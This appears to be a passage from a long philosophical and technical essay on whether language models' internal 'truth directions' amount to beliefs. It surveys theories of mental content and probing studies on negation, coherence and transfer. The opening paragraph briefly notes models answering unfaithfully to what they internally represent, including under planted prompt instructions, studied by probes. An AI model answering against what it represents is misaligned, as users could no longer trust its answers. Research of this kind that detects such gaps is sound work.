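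A failed verdict test wouldn't rule out a belief either. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) describes probes that decode whole claims from activations, such as that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. In three situations where models answered unfaithfully, including one where the prompt contained planted instructions, the probes still recovered what the text had stated. The models evidently didn't base their answers on this information, but they might still use it for other purposes, as a liar uses what he knows to keep his story consistent.

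The umbrella test would be hard to run on a real model because the user's question doesn't contain the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry", so there is no full stop at which to edit whether the model represents it as true. A researcher could add the sentence to the prompt, but the model might bypass the edited state and retrieve the fact from its weights again, much as Othello-GPT's next layer partly restored an edited disc. The advice would then stay the same even if the model normally uses such states as beliefs. An invented fact, such as "the green bag is waterproof", would avoid this because the model could learn it only from the prompt. The experiment would then test how the model uses information in the prompt, but not how it uses what it learned in training.

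## What fixes the content of an internal state

A frog snaps at a passing fly. It also snaps at a small dark pellet tossed past it, and swallows it. The same brain cells respond both times and trigger the snap, so the frog has and uses an internal state that carries information. The frog was wrong about the pellet if that state means "fly", but right if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet wasn't food.

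*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation. It points out that researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at them, but still debate whether its activity means something like "frog food" or "small moving objects". Frogs reportedly strike at cardboard cutouts that share only the general shape and movement of a worm. This shows which features the frog responds to, but it doesn't settle the debate because both sides can accept it.

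The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. On this theory, since flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, the state would be about flies-or-pellets, and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A solution has to explain why some causes of a state are part of its content while others lead to mistakes.

### Rival contents for a truth direction

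Suppose true and false sentences separate along a direction in a language model's activations, and shifting the activations along that direction changes what the model writes. The direction could represent whether a sentence is true, whether people widely believe it, whether it sounds plausible to someone who hasn't checked, or whether the text's author would assert it. In the table, the author writes pamphlets claiming that the Earth is flat.

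| Statement | True | Widely believed | Plausible | This author would assert it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No | No | No |
| The colour red enrages bulls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Venus takes longer to turn once than to orbit the sun | Yes | No | No | No |
| The atomic number of tin is 48 | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Earth is flat | No | No | No | Yes |

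The first two statements don't distinguish between the four candidates, and neither do many of the statements used to train probes. The misconception about bulls and the surprising truth about Venus (which takes 243 Earth days to rotate once and 225 to orbit the Sun) separate truth from the other three. The statement about tin, whose atomic number is 50, separates plausibility from the other three, and the last statement does the same for the author's opinion.

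A dataset with only a few statements on which truth and popular belief differ can be misleading. Suppose half the statements are true, half are widely believed, and truth and popular belief agree on 90 percent of them. If a state followed popular belief perfectly, a probe could use it to classify 90 percent of the statements correctly as true or false. The state would carry about 0.53 bits of information about truth, compared with a full bit about popular belief.

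Another candidate for the state's content is what reliable reference works report, which matches the truth in every row of the table. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs truths that nobody has written down. For example, 4,817 × 392 = 1,888,264 is true but probably appears in very few texts. If the state also marked such products correctly, it would be tracking more than what reference works report. But that result would be only weak evidence about what the state tracks in history or medicine, where a model can't work out the answer from the question.

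### Covariation, function and dependence

Some theories of content start from the information a state carries. On Dretske's strict definition of information, a state that carries the information that a fly is present cannot occur without a fly, so it can never be wrong. Dretske therefore distinguished what a state represents from the information it carries on a given occasion. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the period in which the animal learned to use it. If a frog learned to snap in a pond that had flies but no pellets, a pellet thrown later could make it represent a fly when none is there.

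The learning period makes error possible, but it doesn't determine whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing." In a pond without pellets, the state guarantees that there is a fly and that there is a small dark moving thing, so the theory gives no reason to choose one content over the other.

For a language model, the learning period would be training. By Dretske's strict standard, a truth direction carries no information about truth, because even good probes misclassify some sentences. By a weaker standard, which only requires the state to make truth more likely, it carries information about truth, popular belief and plausibility. Choosing the one that covaries best with the state would give it a definite content, but in the 90 percent example that content would be popular belief.

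Ruth Millikan's theory relies on biological function instead. Frogs survived because their ancestors' snaps often brought in food, and the state helped those ancestors only when food was there. On her account, the state is therefore about food, and the pellet causes an error. Karen Neander also relies on function, but she holds that toads' visual states represent small, dark, moving objects. As Goldstein and Levinstein report her view, the states evolved to respond to such objects because toads with these states caught more flies.

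Harding notes that Millikan emphasises the system in the animal that uses the state, whereas Neander emphasises the system that produces it. Harding adds that philosophers on Neander's side usually deny that a state misrepresents when the fault lies in an uncooperative environment. On their view, nothing has gone wrong inside the frog when someone throws pellets at it.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's internal states functions, much as evolution gives functions to an animal's states. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike random mutations, its changes to the weights are directed towards lower error, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters to the theory.

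Even if they are right, the function of a truth direction is still unsettled. On Millikan's approach, it depends on what had to be the case for the state to help reduce error. When a text reads "The matador waved his cape, because bulls are enraged by the colour", the best prediction is "red", since the author is likely to write that. On such texts the state helps by tracking what the author would assert. But an expedition's diary may describe what happened after the crew relied on a bad map, and a state that tracks where the coast really is could help predict the next entry. On this approach, pre-training might therefore select for tracking assertion in some texts and truth in others.

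Later training complicates this further because, as Harding points out, models go through several stages of training with different objectives. Training selects for tracking what human raters believe if they reward answers they agree with, and more directly for correctness if a program checks whether a proof is valid. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can also give a state a function.

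Jerry Fodor proposed working out what a state is about by checking which of its causes depend on which. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, both zebras and mules painted to look like zebras cause thoughts of zebras. The mules wouldn't cause these thoughts if zebras didn't, but zebras would still cause them if the mules didn't. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thoughts are about zebras, and those caused by painted mules are errors.

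Flies and pellets both trigger the frog's state because they are small, dark and moving. The state's links to flies and to pellets don't depend on each other, but both depend on its link to small dark moving things. Fodor accepted that the state is therefore about small dark moving things, so the frog is right about the pellet.

The test is harder to apply to a truth direction. The model receives only words, so the truth of a sentence can affect its activations only through the training texts, which were often written by people who had seen the places and events they described. Applying the test therefore means imagining different training texts, which stretches Fodor's idea, because he meant to compare causal links that hold now. If all the texts said that Paris was in Spain, while the city stayed in France, a model trained on them would presumably mark "Paris is in Spain" the way the actual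 model marks true sentences. The link to truth seems to depend on the link to what people write, and not the other way round, so the direction would represent what people write.

But the same reasoning would apply to someone who has never been to France and has learned about Paris only from books. She too would have been misled if the books were wrong, yet she believes that Paris is in France, not merely that books say so. Either the test fails for knowledge that comes from other people, or something else distinguishes her from the model. She may differ in how she responds to contrary evidence, since she would stop trusting the books if she flew to Paris and found herself in Spain.

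### Structure and success

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances between streets. Structural theories similarly hold that the relations among internal states have to mirror the relations among the things they represent.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that tested for such a structure in GPT-3, a model trained only on text. The researchers gave it 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the researchers paired codes and names at random. The researchers also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name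 but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model still succeeded 36 percent of the time, although it was unlikely to have seen these pairings in training.

The model had evidently learned something about how colours relate to each other. But the rotated version worked just as well, so the relations alone don't determine which point in the structure stands for red; the examples in the prompt had to do that. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that different sets of things can share one structure, so a structural theory needs another theory to supplement it.

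The frog example shows the same limitation. The area of the frog's brain that responds to prey is laid out like a map of what the frog sees, which helps explain how the frog's state can represent where something is. But flies and pellets can occupy the same positions, so the layout doesn't settle whether the thing is a fly.

Truth follows logical rules that plausibility and popular belief do not. Joining two true statements with "and" gives another true statement, but two independent statements that each have a probability of 0.8 have a probability of only 0.64 together. People may also accept several premises and never draw the conclusion. A direction that followed these rules would therefore be more likely to represent truth, and the failures of early probes on sentences with "not" are evidence against the directions those probes found.

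Even a perfect structural match would fit more than one interpretation. The statements that hold in a consistent novel combine in the same way as true ones. Swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" also preserves the structure, because "A or B" is false only when both parts are false, just as "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. Structure alone therefore can't show which end of the direction stands for "true".

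Nicholas Shea's account combines information, structure and function, and focuses on what explains a system's success. In Harding's summary, a state represents a property if it carries information about that property and this information helps to explain how the system performs a task. The system must perform the task robustly because of learning or selection. The correlation between the state and the property must also hold for a single reason, which excludes coincidences.

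If the frog's task is to feed itself, the correlation between its state and food helps to explain how it succeeds, so the state is about food and the frog is wrong about the pellet. If its task is only to hit small moving targets, the correlation with small moving things explains its success, and the frog is right about the pellet. The account therefore determines what the state is about only as precisely as the task is described. Baker and colleagues note that this is a general problem, because the same behaviour can be described as finding a way through a maze, finding food or surviving.

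The truth direction's content also depends on the task. Information about truth explains the model's success if the task is to give users correct answers, but if the task is to continue a flat-earther's pamphlet, information about what he would assert explains it instead. Harding deals with this by having the researcher specify the task, so that a state represents truth relative to the task of labelling sentences, for instance.

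Yetman thinks this makes representation too narrow to explain what it should. A map of Toronto helps its owner walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, or along any other route in the city. Similarly, if a direction represents truth, it should help explain how the model labels sentences, gives advice and checks a proof. Using several tasks would also help rule out rival accounts of what a state represents. A state that tracks what an author would assert is useful for continuing a pamphlet, but it doesn't explain how a model gives correct advice that contradicts the pamphlet.

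### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding's third criterion is that an activation should be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property in question. She distinguishes this from not representing the property at all. Activations that carry no information about grammar don't represent it. If they generally carry that information, they misrepresent grammar when the later layers treat a particular input as having a grammatical property it lacks.

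One of her examples is a hypothetical error by the language model BERT, which classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activation h into h′ so that every plausible probe for parts of speech moves closer to the correct answer, q:

KL(q ‖ g(h′)) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

Here g is a probe and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the edit and 0.8 after it, the distance falls from about 3.3 bits to 0.3. The edit should leave the readings for other properties nearly unchanged. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

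A researcher could test a truth direction in the same way. Suppose a model tells a farm visitor not to wear a red scarf near the bull, and its activations mark "The colour red enrages bulls" as true. The researcher shifts the activations toward "false", and the model now says the colour doesn't matter. By Harding's test, the original state misrepresented the truth of the sentence.

But the test assumes that the state represents whether a claim is true. If the direction instead represented what people commonly believe, the original state would have been correct, since people do believe this about bulls, and the edit would have made it wrong. The advice could still have improved, because the model would have stopped relying on a mistaken popular belief. The test therefore shows the effect of correcting a state relative to a chosen property, but it doesn't show that this property is the state's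 content.

On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Misrepresentation is not among these conditions. Harding wants it to help explain failures, but Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is correct only about the highways will do as well as anyone else if she stays on them.

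The examples show that a correct representation can lead to failure and an incorrect one to success. They don't show that something that can't be wrong could still be a map, and the second example depends on the map being wrong about most of the city. Harding also says only that misrepresentation typically worsens performance, and she treats her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as strict requirements.

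Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, because nobody can know something false. But Harding's criterion concerns whether a kind of activation can misrepresent, not whether every instance can. Someone who knows that Paris is in France can still have false beliefs about where other cities are.

The dispute matters more for belief than for representation in general. Yetman's account deliberately leaves open whether language models have beliefs. A belief must be capable of being false, so showing that a truth direction amounts to belief requires something like Harding's third criterion, whether or not every representation has to meet it.

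*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) isolates a kind of representation with a stricter requirement, that an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer. A state that marks a misconception as true would meet this requirement more clearly if the model itself treated the state as something to correct, for example by revising its answer after reading better evidence.

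Part of the disagreement is about which sense of "representation" is meant. Baker and colleagues distinguish three. In the weakest sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. In the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. In the third, the state must actually affect what the system does. They don't rank the three, because each suits different research questions.

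In the weakest sense of representation, which requires only that a state carry information, misrepresentation is impossible. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who wears glasses that shift or flip the image and reaches to the wrong side of an object. Her visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain her mistake.

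The second sense allows for error by bringing in a task. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds to the outlet in the same way. In terms of information alone, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, it has misrepresented the outlet as a face. As with the frog, the task solves the disjunction problem, but the researcher has to assume what the task is.

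A linear probe on a model's activations provides evidence of representation in the second sense, because it shows that information is in an accessible format. Interventions provide evidence of representation in the third. But the third sense doesn't settle content either, since everyone agrees that the frog's state causes the snap and the state's content is still disputed. Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content depend on hypotheses about what the system's goals are and how its parts contribute to them. They also think a system could have representations in all three senses without having beliefs.

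### The argument from next-token prediction

Some philosophers and researchers think that a language model's goal settles what its states are about. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In his view, the user is really asking the model which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. He thinks the model performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, even though a reader sees a fact about the world in the first case, a nursery rhyme in the second and a fact about a fictional character in the third.

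Shanahan infers that a model without any surrounding system doesn't really know anything. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". Nobody could know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state a fact.

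*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any implicit beliefs language models have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. The reason given is that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, including the later stages, where human feedback may determine which completion counts as correct.

Levinstein and Herrmann's comparison with evolution also applies here. What a system is trained to do doesn't determine how it does it, so a model could predict text by representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein give the same reply and add that the original argument would also cast doubt on human minds.

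The reply is right that being trained only to predict a sequence doesn't prevent a network from representing the situation that produces the sequence. Othello-GPT learned only to predict lists of moves, yet it uses an internal state that corresponds to the board. Shanahan anticipated the suggestion that large models might develop such mechanisms, and answered that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't in themselves be sensitive to whether its words are true. In one sense this is mistaken, because activations do differ between many true and false sentences. His stronger point is that a model on its own can't check its words against anything outside the text.

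Levinstein and Herrmann's reply shows that a predictor could represent truth, but not that any particular model does, or for which subjects. Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of legal moves determines the board. Ordinary writing doesn't determine the facts, since people repeat misconceptions and tell lies. A model could predict such writing by representing the world and how people get it wrong, or by representing only what different people tend to say.

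The comparison with evolution leaves the same gap. A frog that eats only pellets starves, even if many other frogs eat them too. But pre-training rewards a model as much for predicting a popular mistake as for predicting a fact. Training that runs code or checks calculations is closer to the frog's situation, because a wrong answer fails even if it is popular.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that his earlier argument was about the use of words. He holds that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" for a model as one would for a person who said the same thing. He rejects the reading that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations where someone finds something out and changes what they do. A person can go and check whether a pot is full of water, for example,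 but a simple chatbot can't.

He describes a series of systems for which the word becomes more and more appropriate, from a bare model to a chatbot, then to systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and then to robots. On his view, then, whether the word is appropriate depends partly on what the model is connected to. A model connected to a camera could look at the pot and correct its internal state about it. But being able to check one claim doesn't determine what the model's states represent when it reads many others that it never checks.

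### Whether a model's states can refer to things

A related objection is that a model trained only on text can't refer to things. On a simple causal theory, a person's perception of a cat is about cats because cats cause it, and a text-only model has never encountered a cat. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's states, so a causal chain still connects cats to those states. They add that a representation needn't be caused by what it represents. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both.

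Bender and Koller illustrate the objection with a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on messages sent by cable between two islands. It learns their patterns well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then someone invents a catapult and writes about it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, including the catapult, so according to the objection it can't represent a catapult.

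Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm view about the octopus. They point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. This seems possible in principle, though they acknowledge little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses about the world. They also reply that the objection doesn't apply in the same way to models that receive images as well as text.

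Some philosophers think a state's content comes from its role within the system, meaning what leads to it and what follows from it. Harding notes that this may be enough for properties of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. For things outside the text, the theory has to add an account of reference or include roles that extend beyond the model. Mollo and Millière suggest that later training can help connect the model's states to those things if it gives the model tasks that involve the world.

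Knowing what a state refers to still wouldn't settle what a truth direction represents. Suppose a model's state for "Paris" refers to the city. When the model reads "Paris is in France", its activations could represent the sentence as true or as widely believed. Both contents refer to Paris, and they differ only when people are wrong about the city.

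## Partial, coarse and uneven representations of truth

If a state in a language model imperfectly tracks whether claims are true, one could say that it partly represents truth, much as BigVAE's developer held that aboutness comes in degrees. "Partly" could refer to the model's confidence, how fine the state's distinctions are, which subjects it covers, or how well the word "belief" fits it. An experiment that measures one of these may show nothing about the others.

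### Four kinds of partiality

A model has a low credence in a claim when it represents the claim in full but isn't confident that it's true. For example, it might represent the claim that Canberra is in Australia with a credence of only 0.6. More evidence could raise the credence without changing which claim the model represents.

A state is coarse when it draws fewer distinctions than the claim does. A weather symbol for "wet" covers rain, sleet and snow, so being more confident that it is wet doesn't help anyone tell which is falling.

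A state has limited coverage when it tracks truth in some subjects but not others. This doesn't weaken the beliefs that do exist. Someone with no opinions about tax law can still fully believe that it is raining.

A state can also meet the requirements for belief only to a degree. Herrmann and Levinstein allow this for all four of their requirements, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The degree measures how well "belief" describes the state, not how confident the model is, so a state that met all four requirements well could still encode a credence of 0.5. Herrmann and Levinstein don't give a rule for weighing the requirements against each other, so it is unclear whether a coherent state that the model seldom uses is more belief-like than an incoherent one it uses constantly.

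Coarse knowledge should often lead to low credences. If someone knows only that Paris is in Europe and considers each of Europe's forty-odd countries equally likely, she should give "Paris is in Germany" a credence of about 2 percent. An internal state that marked the sentence as true just because Germany is also in Europe would be mistaken.

### A detector that only registers continents

A state with exactly this fault would accept a sentence if the city and the country it names are on the same continent, and reject it otherwise.

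| Statement | True | Same continent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Paris is in Germany | No | Yes | Accept |
| Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | Reject |

The state is 75 percent accurate about truth and 100 percent accurate about whether the city and country share a continent. A state that tracked truth but was wrong at random a quarter of the time would also be 75 percent accurate about truth. The two states differ in which statements they get wrong, as a larger set with the same proportions shows.

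| Kind of statement | Number | Errors of the continent detector | Expected errors of the noisy truth detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| False, same continent | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| False, different continent | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Each detector classifies 300 of the 400 statements correctly, but their verdicts carry different amounts of information. When the continent detector rejects a statement, the statement is certainly false. When it accepts one, the probability that it is true rises only from 50 to 67 percent. On average, the continent detector's verdict provides about 0.31 bits of information about truth, compared with 0.19 bits for the noisy detector.

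Changing the mix of false statements also distinguishes the two detectors. The continent detector would score 100 percent if every false statement named a country on the wrong continent, but 50 percent if they all named countries on the right one. The noisy detector would score about 75 percent in both cases. Researchers often create false statements by swapping in random values, as Azaria and Mitchell did, and this favours a coarse detector. If only a fifth of the wrong countries were on the right continent, the continent detector would be 90 percent accurate.

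Rewording can help too. If the noisy detector's errors were independent across three wordings of a sentence, a majority vote would raise its accuracy from 75 to about 84 percent. A vote wouldn't help the continent detector, because Paris and Germany are on the same continent however the sentence is worded.

A probe that detects only a coarse property can also score well on real tasks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers to predict Othello boards from a record of who had placed each disc that didn't track which discs had later changed colour. The best classifier got 80 percent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white discs on Othello-GPT's activations got only 74 percent right, so its score is no evidence that it detects more than where each player's discs were placed. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent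 for the classifier, so it must be detecting something finer.

### What coherence requires

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement has two parts, consistency and richness. Consistency means that beliefs of the yes-or-no kind shouldn't contradict each other, or at least not much. If they come in degrees, they should roughly obey the laws of probability, which include

p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

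p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

Suppose a probe reads a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. Its reading for "A and B" should then be between 0.7 and 0.8, because a lower value would push "A or B" above 1 and a higher one would make "A and B" more likely than B alone.

Consistency also requires the probe to give the same reading to sentences with the same meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, although no rule of logic for "and", "or" and "not" connects them.

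Richness requires the same decoding method to work on logical combinations of sentences. A probe that can decode the model's attitude to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author" should also be able to decode the model's attitude to the two sentences joined with "and".

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief usually define credences over a whole system of connected claims, and Donald Davidson thought that an attitude that didn't cohere with any others wouldn't be a belief. Second, the requirement tests the measuring technique, because a reading that changes with the order of two joined sentences can't be measuring an opinion about the world. Third, without some coherence there is no good way to say what the model believes. If a probe gave very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller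 than or equal to seven", nobody would know which to take as the model's view.

They don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. They also leave open how a model's beliefs should relate over time, for example before and after a user tells it something new. The requirement applies to what researchers decode from activations, not to the probabilities a model states in its answers.

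Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But many states other than beliefs are also coherent. The continent detector could handle "not" and "and" perfectly, because whether two places share a continent is a yes-or-no matter. Only claims that exclude each other for geographical reasons would reveal its incoherence. If it gave both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" a probability of 0.9, the sum would be 1.8, although at most one can be true.

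### What uniformity requires

Uniformity requires one way of decoding to work for every subject, including cities, numbers and the qualities that predict job performance. If the model represented truth along the same line in activation space for cities and numbers, but in opposite directions, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two ways of decoding.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, with true sentences about cities at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them. If true and false sums lie at the same points as true and false sentences about cities, the probe works for sums too. If true sums lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1), it gives every sum a score of zero. If true sums lie at (−1, 0) and false ones at (1, 0), it gets every sum wrong.

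If a model represented truth uniformly across subjects, researchers could test a method on questions with known answers, then use it to read the model's opinion on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between having a single truth direction for all sentences and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. They cite weak evidence against strong uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction could differ even between sentences about cities that contain "not" and those that don't.

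### Two directions for sentences with and without "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for this difference in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false sentences separate within a plane, which two directions span. Along one direction, true sentences lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, true and false swap sides when "not" appears. A simple formula for this picture is

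h = μ + t G + t s P

Here μ is the average activation, t is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. G is the general truth direction, and P is the direction that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

For affirmative sentences, h = μ + t (G + P), so a probe trained only on these will tend to learn the direction G + P. For negated sentences, h = μ + t (G − P). Measured from the average, the probe's score for a negated sentence is then

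t (G − P) · (G + P) = t (|G|² − |P|²)

If G is longer than P, the probe also works on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones. If P is longer, it labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer, whereas Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

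A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other affirmative sentences from layer 4 onward, but its score on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, it worked on both. The formula fits this change. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. By layer 16, G accounted for more than P, which was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property of how it represents truth.

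The product t s is 1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for both sentences about Paris and Spain. So P separates sentences by whether the city and the country go together, regardless of the word "not". The early layers seem to compute this association, and later layers combine it with "not" to get the truth of the whole sentence.

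*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that reached 94 percent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and adds that information about truth gets lost or stops being linearly readable in later layers. Poulis and colleagues' results don't fit this well, because their probe for simple facts still worked at layer 25 on negated sentences and on pairs of facts joined with "and".

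### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others were equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13".

Representations of true and false statements separated in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later, and often less well, for sums and for counting over longer lists. A probe trained on the counting task was almost perfect with lists of two cities, perhaps because the model could just check two facts. The score fell to about 0.8 with three cities and changed little with longer lists.

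Transfer was weaker again from shorter lists and sums to longer ones. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But a probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, so arithmetic and geography can share a direction when the arithmetic is easy.

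Some of the weak scores may reflect ignorance rather than a lack of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement applies only to questions a model should be able to answer, and a model with eight billion parameters may be unable to work out a sum with three operations while reading it. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. They acknowledge that harder statements were also longer, and that they used only linear probes on the last token. The same limit on difficulty appeared in all four models they tested, but none had more than about nine billion parameters.

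Another test put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, this made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the added text. Probes trained on sums with one or two operations now transferred better to simple facts, with average scores of 1.0 and 0.96.

Transfer may have improved because the shared direction represents the answer the model is about to give, rather than because the model brings its verdicts into a common form when asked for them. When the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were again close to the original ones. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with nonsense or with "Read the following sentence", transfer was about the same as without any added text. Transfer therefore improved when the model was about to give a verdict, which is also when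 a plan to write "yes" or "no" would be present.

### How much transfer the wording explains

A probe's success on a new dataset is weaker evidence about the model if the statements' wording alone would have produced the same verdicts. Garg tested this on Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on fragments of words and short phrases, without a language model. Within most of the datasets, the classifiers' accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But it was 97 to 99 percent for statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a probe's success within those datasets is little evidence about the model.

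The next table compares the floors for transfer between datasets with the accuracy Marks and Tegmark published for their probes on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
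| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

To express how far a probe gets beyond the wording, Garg divides its lead over the floor by the largest lead it could have had:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the first row, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Wording can't explain that result. The second row is stronger evidence about truth, because a probe that measured only a sentence's probability would have failed on translations with "not".

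In the last row, the classifier got every statement wrong. The cue it had learned gave the wrong answers because a large first number is a sign of truth in "Ninety is larger than sixty" but of falsehood in "Ninety is smaller than sixty". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly, so it may have been detecting the order of the numbers. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing.

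Both successful probes were trained on opposites, either sentences with "larger" and "smaller" or sentences about cities with and without "not". Training on opposites cancels any cue that reverses between them. In the formula with G and P, the average difference between true and false sentences is G + P for affirmative sentences and G − P for negated ones, and averaging the two leaves only G. The failures therefore show that a probe trained on one kind of sentence may miss a general direction, not that the models lacked one.

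### Statements that are neither true nor false

Sorting sentences into true and false is itself coarse, because some sentences are neither. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used made-up statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which no model can have learned anything about. They also used statements from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean.

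Researchers trained a probe on activations from each of sixteen open models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled the made-up statements as true, retrained the probe and measured the share of its classifications of the original statements that changed. This was 4.8 percent for the locations of cities, 12.2 percent for what medicines treat and 40.6 percent for the meanings of words. Relabelling fictional statements instead changed only 1.1 percent of classifications for cities and 1.3 percent for medicines.

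Dies and colleagues take the changes as a sign that the models' representations of truth are brittle. They draw on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a rational belief should survive small changes in the evidence. But the models in this experiment received no new evidence. Their activations stayed the same, and only the labels given to the probe changed. Changing those labels doesn't make the models' representations unstable, just as a person's beliefs don't become unstable when someone else uses the word "true" differently.

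The size of the effect also depends partly on the data. The set about word meanings contained 3,500 made-up statements and 2,469 true ones, so relabelling more than doubled the number of "true" examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the set about medicines had proportionally fewer made-up statements than the set about cities but still produced more changes.

The experiment shows that a linear boundary can't easily place made-up statements on the same side as true ones without moving some true statements to the other side, especially for word meanings. It doesn't show whether the models treat a claim about Norminsk as an open question. To find out, researchers would have to test what the models do with such a claim.

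### A test of all four requirements

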